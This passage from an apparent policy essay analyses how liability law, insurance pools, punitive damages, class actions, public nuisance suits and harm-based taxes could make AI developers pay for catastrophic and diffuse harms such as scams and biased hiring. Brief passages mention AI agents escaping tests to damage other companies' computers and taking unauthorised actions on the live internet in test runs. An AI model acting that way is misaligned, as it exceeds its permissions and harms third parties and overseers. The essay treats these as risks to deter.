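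CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for AI and cites an industry group's sketch, in which developers would cover about the first $500 million and an industry-funded pool would add tens of billions. The federal government would back both. Victims of a disaster would be much more certain of some payment than they are today.

The effect on the developer depends on whether the law also caps liability. Suppose the industry fund holds $30 billion, five developers contribute equally, and nobody owes anything beyond that. The developer that caused the $1 trillion harm would lose $6.5 billion, so the precaution would be worth about $3 million a year to it, compared with $50 million under ordinary liability. The capped scheme would be good for victims but would give the developer less incentive to take precautions than having no scheme at all.

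The government could correct this by charging for its part of the cover. A fair premium for the remaining $969.5 billion would be about $970 million a year, and the precaution would cut it by $485 million. The developer would then have almost the full incentive to take the precaution, even though it could never pay for the disaster. But the government would have to estimate a 0.1 per cent risk and notice when a precaution halved it. If it charged every developer the same premium, it would subsidize the most dangerous ones.

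There are other reasons not to copy the nuclear scheme closely. CSIS points out that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one federal regulator, and that an accident happens at a particular plant. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and lawyers could argue for years about whether those losses counted as one event. The statute would need to define an event, set the minimum loss and name the official who decides. Nuclear operators are also careful largely because the federal regulator inspects them and can shut them down, so their safety record is weak evidence that the liability scheme works.

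### Damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil would make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that these damages would apply when a harm the developer can pay for is correlated with an uninsurable risk.

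Suppose the fault that could cause the $1 trillion harm also has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million one, for example when an agent escapes a test and damages another company's computers. The developer can pay only $100 billion of the larger harm, which leaves an expected $900 million a year uncovered. To recover that amount through the smaller accident, a court would have to award punitive damages of $900 million divided by 0.05, or $18 billion, when the accident happens. If the precaution halves the chance of both harms, it saves the developer an expected $450 million a year in punitive damages and $50 million in ordinary liability. The total of $500 million equals the precaution's full value to society.

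In theory, punitive damages are the best of the remedies that rely on courts, because the developer pays while it is still solvent and a court still exists to order the payment. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

The award would be 1,800 times the actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Most states also require malice or recklessness, whereas Weil's reasoning would apply to a developer that was merely unlucky. A legislature could remove the malice or recklessness requirement, but not the constitutional limit. Courts do sometimes consider the harm that the defendant's conduct might have caused, but few judges would be willing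 to extend this to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

The figures are also very uncertain. Experts could reasonably put the chance of the disaster at 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The award would fall to $1.8 billion at the lower probability and rise to $180 billion, more than the developer has, at the higher one. Research on how small failures relate to large ones might narrow the range.

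A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. If it trained its agents never to damage other companies' computers during tests, it could save $900 million a year in expected punitive damages and leave the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent. Weil proposes limiting the award according to how much the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. That is sensible, but a jury would have to decide another question that AI researchers know little about.

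### Why the threat of ruin may not be enough

Some disasters would leave no court to award damages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5 per cent. Neither the ARCH Act nor shared residual liability has any effect on a developer in such a case, because nobody would be alive to collect. Developers would die too, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid it. But a developer who accepts a small risk to his own life for a large reward may also be imposing that risk on eight billion other people. Only payments due before the disaster, such as premiums, government charges or punitive damages for near misses, could make him account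 for the risk to them.

The people who run a developer may also give the threat of bankruptcy too little weight because they think their model is safe. A founder who believes the chance of disaster is 0.01 per cent, and that a precaution would halve it, will value the precaution at $5 million a year instead of $50 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win. Similarly, the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Even a founder who estimates the risk correctly might not take the precaution. An expected loss of $100 million a year is small if a few months' lead over competitors is worth billions. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its filing that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz adds that a special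 class of shares will let Anthropic's founders largely control the company indefinitely, so more cautious shareholders may not be able to overrule them.

A premium based on an insurer's or regulator's estimate avoids part of this problem, because the founder has to pay it whatever he believes. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since a person with no money left to lose may still fear prison. Such penalties could suit a founder who conceals a known danger but would be too harsh for an honest misjudgement.

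Case law may also develop too slowly to guide developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment and that most viable claims settle first, so courts produce few precedents. By the time an appeals court decided whether a developer had been careless, the model in question would be long out of date. A statute such as the ARCH Act would help because developers would know the rule before the first disaster, though they would still have to believe that someone would enforce it.

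Near misses offer an earlier chance to act, and recent ones suggest that loss of control over agents gives some warning. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs that the UK's AI Security Institute described in August 2026. But another article from the Institute for Law & AI accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. For example, a model that helps someone create a new pathogen might cause no harm that anyone could sue over until the pathogen spreads.

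### What regulation would have to supply

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability to regulation because it directly addresses the risks that developers impose on others. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to choose one, partly because damages cannot make a company take proper care against harms larger than it can pay for. The $1 trillion example supports their view unless courts adopt something like the punitive damages Weil proposes, which looks unlikely to happen soon.

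A regulator would have to base required precautions on the whole harm, including the part the developer could not pay for. If the precaution costs $400 million a year, it is worth taking, but a developer with only $100 billion to lose would not take it voluntarily. The regulator would also need its own evidence of how dangerous a model is, since the developer's estimate may be too low. This evidence would have to come from access to unreleased models, reports of near misses, and tests that the developer does not control.

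The regulator would also need the power to stop a release. Shavell points out that a company under safety regulation only has to follow the rules and does not pay for the harm that remains. The company could therefore release a model that does more harm than good, as it could under negligence. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse permission or charge the company for the remaining risk.

Existing state laws supply only part of this. According to CSIS, Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and both Illinois and New York require outside audits. But neither state licenses the auditors, sets standards for their independence or gives the results any legal effect. Connecticut will license up to five independent verifiers in a voluntary trial from July 2027. CSIS favours this model, though its research received funding from Fathom, the non-profit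 that developed the model.

Regulators may know less than developers, write rules that soon go out of date, or set the standard too low under pressure from the industry. Shielding developers that comply therefore weakens their incentive to prevent harm, by an amount that depends on the size of the harm. A bill in Ohio would presume that a developer is not liable for a harm if a licensed verifier had approved its system for that kind of risk. Victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the verifier, or concealment of a danger. The state would give up a tenth of the proper incentive for the $1 trillion harm, but nearly all of it for the $10 billion harm, where strict liability could supply the whole incentive.

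## Harms spread thinly over many people

Suppose five million people each lose $40 to an AI-assisted scam text that asks for a small fee to release a parcel. The losses total $200 million, which a leading developer could easily pay. But the court filing fee alone could exceed $40, so nobody sues and the developer pays nothing.

### Why the size of the claims is only part of the problem

Even if the scam's victims could combine their claims at no cost, they would have trouble winning because they lost only money. American and English courts seldom make a careless stranger pay for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of households out of a Los Angeles suburb, and local businesses lost customers. California's highest court held that the gas company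 did not owe the businesses their lost income, mainly because such claims would have no natural limit. The scam's victims could recover from the criminals, since fraud is a tort that covers financial loss, but probably not from a developer that was merely careless.

Some losses give nobody a legal claim. If fake articles crowd out reliable ones, readers are worse off, but defamation law protects only the people a false statement is about. US federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists, and the Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses claim damages for the false flags. A person who merely came across misleading articles has a much weaker case.

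Several firms also contribute to each $40 loss. One company's model may have written the message, while a phone network carried it and a bank moved the money. Since October 2024, Britain has usually required the sending and receiving payment firms to reimburse anyone a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, and to split the cost equally. This rule avoids long arguments about fault, but AI developers pay nothing under it. Firms may also deduct up to £100 from a claim, so a victim of the parcel scam might get nothing back.

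Finally, parcel scams existed before language models. If three million of the five million victims would have lost their $40 without the models, the models caused $80 million of the harm, an attributable fraction of 40 per cent. A court would need evidence for that figure, and such evidence is hard to get.

### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which makes a $40 claim worth a lawyer's time. But to allow a class action for damages, a federal judge must find that the questions the class members share matter more than the questions that differ between them. The scam victims received different messages, possibly from different models, and some would have fallen for a scam that a person wrote, so a judge would probably refuse to treat them as a class.

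Arbitration clauses also limit class actions. Many companies' terms of service require customers to bring disputes one at a time before a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which began with a $30.22 charge on a phone advertised as free, the US Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce such terms. A developer can therefore use its terms to block a class action by users who followed its chatbot's bad advice, but not one by the scam victims, who never agreed to those terms.

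Class actions have no special rule for dividing the loss among defendants, so the state's usual rules apply. The terms of a settlement can matter more to the developer. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that in the median consumer settlement with a claims process, 9 per cent of eligible people claimed their money. If a settlement promised $40 to each of the five million victims, at that rate they would claim $18 million of the $200 million. A developer that could keep the rest would have much less reason to prevent the next scam than one that had to pay the full amount into a fund.

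The EU lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, though its Product Liability Directive would not cover these losses.

### Public nuisance and the opioid cases

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or river. A government can sue without identifying individual victims, and it traditionally seeks abatement, a court order requiring the defendant to stop the interference or pay to remedy it.

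Some AI harms are spread thinly over many people. In the suit over the attack on Hugging Face, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that computer users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A business that spends $5,000 on extra security because of such attacks, but never suffers one, would struggle to recover that money in a negligence claim.

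Many American cities and counties sued companies that made, distributed and sold opioid painkillers for public nuisance. Two Ohio counties sued the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart and won before a jury in 2021. Simmons Hanly Conroy, a law firm that represented the counties, puts the crisis's cost at more than $1 billion in each. According to Medical Xpress' *3 big pharmacy chains must pay $650 million to Ohio counties* (2022), the judge attributed a third of the abatement cost to the three chains and most of the rest to drug makers and distributors, and ordered the chains to pay $650.5 million over 15 years. The law firm reports that the chains were jointly and severally liable for this sum, though the judge used several liability to divide the abatement cost between them and the rest of the industry.

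The distributors McKesson and AmerisourceBergen had 60 per cent of Baltimore's prescription opioid market, according to city lawyers cited by the Miami Herald. Baltimore City Circuit Court's *Baltimore v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2025) explains that the jury's award implied the two had caused 97 per cent of the harm from the city's opioid epidemic. The judge thought the evidence supported just under 20 per cent at most. A company that can't tell whether its share of liability will be 20 or 97 per cent can't work out what a precaution is worth.

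Ohio's highest court held in December 2024 that the counties could not bring such claims, which threatened their award (Smyth, 2024, *Ohio Supreme Court says counties can’t sue pharmacy chains*). Maryland's highest court threw out Baltimore's award in 2026, saying it had never let a government recover damages for public nuisance (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict*). California's courts have been more receptive. They made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older houses without proof of whose paint was in which house. A developer's exposure to public nuisance claims therefore depends heavily on the state.

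### Suits by attorneys general

A state attorney general does not need a judge to approve a class, and the arbitration clauses that users accept do not bind the state. Consumer protection laws often let the state win by proving that a company misled people, without having to show what anyone lost.

Attorneys general have started to use these powers against AI developers. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026). Eight more attorneys general sued in October and demanded stronger safeguards, particularly for young users (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, 2026). Stan compares the litigation to the states' suits against tobacco companies in the 1990s, which ended in settlements worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

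Under the main tobacco settlement, reached in 1998, cigarette companies make annual payments. The total rises and falls with the number of cigarettes sold, and each company pays according to its current share of sales. This works much like a tax on cigarettes, so a company can reduce its payments by selling fewer cigarettes but not by making them less deadly. The largest opioid settlement, reached with three distributors in 2021, instead fixed each company's percentage regardless of its later conduct, at about 38 per cent for McKesson and 31 per cent for each of the others.

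Settlements can also require defendants to change their conduct. According to the National Opioid Settlement website, CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had to improve their monitoring of suspicious orders, among other changes. For an AI developer, a requirement like this might prevent more harm than the payment, especially if an outside monitor checked that the developer complied.

Attorneys general have limited staff, however, and most face elections, so they have more reason to sue over a school shooting than over five million losses of $40. A developer may never be sued, and if it is, the case will probably settle for a sum that reflects bargaining more than measured harm.

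### Laws that charge firms by contribution

Vermont and New York have tried a different approach to the costs of climate change. Vermont acted first, in 2024, after severe floods the previous summer. According to Insurance Journal's *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit* (2026), it modelled its law on the federal "superfund" law, which taxed oil and chemical companies to clean up toxic sites. New York followed in December 2024 with a plan to collect $75 billion over 25 years for flood protection and similar projects.

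*N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 76-0103* sets the formula for fossil fuel companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024. Each company pays a share of the total equal to its emissions above a billion tons, divided by all the companies' combined emissions above that level. If only three companies qualified, with 11, 6 and 4 billion tons, their excesses would be 10, 5 and 3 billion, and they would owe about $41.7 billion, $20.8 billion and $12.5 billion of the $75 billion total. Companies owe their shares regardless of fault, and nobody has to trace a particular flood to a particular company's oil.

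Climate superfund laws raise money but do little to change behaviour, because they charge for emissions that have already happened. Bridget Asay, a lawyer defending Vermont's law, called it a "one-time financial assessment" in court, according to NRDC's *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law*. An oil company can't reduce its bill by polluting less today, though it might worry about a second law.

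A legislature could write a version for AI that charged for current harm. Suppose AI causes $80 million in fraud, with $40 million from developer A's model, $24 million from B's and $16 million from C's, and B has 30 per cent of all use. B could add safeguards that halve the harm from its model, reducing the total to $68 million.

| How the law sets payments | B pays without safeguards | B pays with safeguards | B saves |
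|---|---|---|---|
| Past harm only | $24 million | $24 million | $0 |
| Share of use, total updated yearly | $24 million | $20.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Share of harm, total fixed at $80 million | $24 million | $14.1 million | $9.9 million |
| Share of harm, total updated yearly | $24 million | $12 million | $12 million |

Only the last version gives B the full value of its safeguards. When developers pay by share of use, most of that value goes to B's competitors, as it does under market-share liability. When the total is fixed, B pays less only because A and C pay more, and a developer with no competitors would owe the whole $80 million whatever it did.

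The Vermont General Assembly's *Liability of responsible parties* is closer to the last row than New York's law, because it bases liability on the state treasurer's estimate of what the emissions cost Vermont rather than on a fixed sum. It also makes companies in the same corporate group jointly and severally liable for each other's bills. A similar clause would stop an AI developer from leaving its liability in a subsidiary with no assets.

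Both laws face court challenges. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, ruled against New York's law in a case brought by 22 states and several industry groups. She held that the federal Clean Air Act does not allow a state to impose this liability for emissions from outside its borders, and that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign affairs (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*, 2026). A second federal judge ruled against the law in September. New York has appealed both rulings (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan*, 2026). The challenge to Vermont's law was still pending in September. On 5 October the US Supreme Court heard a related case on whether local governments can sue oil companies over climate costs (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local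 governments’ climate change lawsuits*, 2026).

The Clean Air Act does not cover AI, so the main reason for these rulings would not apply. But if Congress passed an AI law, developers could make a similar argument against state charges. The objection about foreign affairs could also apply if a state counted worldwide use of a developer's systems. A state would be safer charging only for harm to its own residents.

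### What would take the place of emissions

Climate laws are much easier to apply because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Regulators can look up how much oil a company extracted and multiply that amount by a standard factor to estimate the resulting emissions. Vermont uses factors that the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes.

AI has no such unit for measuring harm. Computing power measures only the size of a model, and counting tokens, like using market shares, would treat legal drafting and scam messages alike. A regulator would need a separate factor for each model and each type of harm, and would have to revise it whenever the developer changed the model.

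Part of this is feasible. Suppose B's model handles two billion conversations a month and an auditor examines a random million of them. If 50 involve writing scams, the best estimate is 100,000 a month, with a range of roughly 74,000 to 132,000 because of sampling error. A larger sample would narrow that range. The auditor could then see whether new safeguards had halved the number.

Converting conversations into dollar losses is much harder, because one conversation may produce a message that a criminal sends to a million phones and another may produce nothing. A careful criminal can also make an innocent-looking request, such as "a polite reminder about a parcel fee". The regulator cannot sample conversations with open-weight models run on private computers. It could instead estimate total fraud losses from surveys and bank records, then divide the AI-caused part according to use and test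 results. The shares might be reasonable for the large hosted models, but the total would be uncertain because good data on AI-enabled fraud are still scarce.

### Fraud

Of the existing legal routes, a consumer protection suit probably has the best chance of holding a developer liable when its model helps scammers. Such a suit works best if the developer advertised safeguards it did not have. As in California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, the developer could therefore reduce its risk just by promising less.

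Florida's attorney general wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. If the fine applied to each crime, a developer with a safer model would pay less. But somebody has to discover the crimes, and the developer would be better off not looking for them. A charge based on each developer's estimated share of fraud avoids this problem because the estimate doesn't depend on developers reporting their own models' crimes. Fraud is a good place to try such a charge because the losses are already measured in dollars and trials of scam messages are fairly cheap.

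### Biased decisions by one model

A thousand employers might use the same model to screen job applications. If it passed 20 per cent of the 400,000 applicants from one ethnic group, and a corrected version would have passed 22 per cent, the bias would have deprived the group of 8,000 interviews. If each lost interview were worth an average of $5,000 in pay, the harm would be $40 million, or only $100 per applicant.

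The law already recognises this kind of loss, and a class action is easier to bring when the same model harmed everyone. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women, largely because thousands of managers had made separate decisions about their pay and promotion. If one model scored all job applicants in the same way, they have the common question that those women lacked. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California held in 2024 that a maker of hiring software could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide.

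The baseline is also unusually easy to establish. If the employers kept the applications, an expert can run them through the corrected model and see who would have passed, whereas a fraud can't be rerun this way. Damages would be proportional to the measured bias, so a developer that halved the bias would owe about half as much.

Suits against individual employers would miss some of the harm. If ten employers each reject 80 per cent of applicants independently, an applicant has about an 11 per cent chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance can reach 80 per cent. A claim against the model's supplier is the natural way to deal with that harm.

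The company that made a hiring tool may have built it on another company's foundation model, whose developer is harder to hold liable. Even Colorado's new law, which divides fault between developers and deployers, excuses a developer from liability for uses it did not intend. The developer may still feel some pressure, because the toolmaker can demand a fairer model or switch to a competitor. This is still the most promising of the three cases for ordinary litigation.

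### Damage to public information

No existing rule makes a developer pay when its model floods the internet with plausible falsehoods. Readers have no claim, and an American court probably would not treat accurate information as a public right that a nuisance suit can protect. The First Amendment would make any such claim even harder. A person defamed by a fake article can sue, and a company may be able to sue when a scammer uses its name, but those cases cover only a small part of the harm.

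Measurement would be even harder under a statute. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. A regulator could not work out from that finding how many voters changed their minds last year, or how much harm each change did. Someone would also have to decide which articles were false, and a government that charged developers for "harmful" information could easily charge them for criticism of itself.

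A better approach is to regulate conduct that an inspector can check, such as whether a developer labels its images or lets one customer run ten thousand fake accounts. A fine for breaking these rules gives the developer a reason to comply without anyone having to put a price on public trust. But it gives the developer no reason to do more than the rules require.

### Fines and taxes instead of lawsuits

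Many economists would tax the harm directly instead of relying on lawsuits, an idea Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. If B had to pay a dollar in tax for each dollar of fraud its model caused, adding the safeguards would cut its yearly bill from $24 million to $12 million, as in the last row of the table.

Such a tax has advantages over tort for diffuse harms. No victim has to sue, and the rule on pure economic loss does not apply. The developer pays every year, so it learns fairly soon whether its safeguards have saved it money. Victims would not automatically receive anything, but it would be wasteful to look for the two million people the models harmed among the five million who lost $40. The state could spend the money on blocking scams, much as New York planned to spend its climate money on flood protection.

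The usual objection to a tax is that it needs the same measurements as a lawsuit, which is mostly right. The tax office would still have to estimate how much fraud would have happened without AI and how dangerous each model was. If it instead taxed tokens at a flat rate, a spelling checker and a scam writer would pay the same tax for the same number of tokens, and B's safeguards would not lower its tax.

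But a tax can work with less accurate estimates. A regulator makes one estimate for the whole country each year instead of one for every case, and it can require data from all the developers at once. It also does not have to determine which model caused which person's loss. If the regulator recognised only half of B's improvement, B would still save $6 million a year, more than it would save if the law charged developers by share of use.

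Courts are better than a tax at handling unexpected harms. A legislature can tax only the harms it has thought of, and it may take years to add a new one, but a victim can sue over a new kind of injury as soon as it happens. Lawsuits and a tax could operate together if a developer could deduct from its tax bill the damages it had already paid for the same harm.
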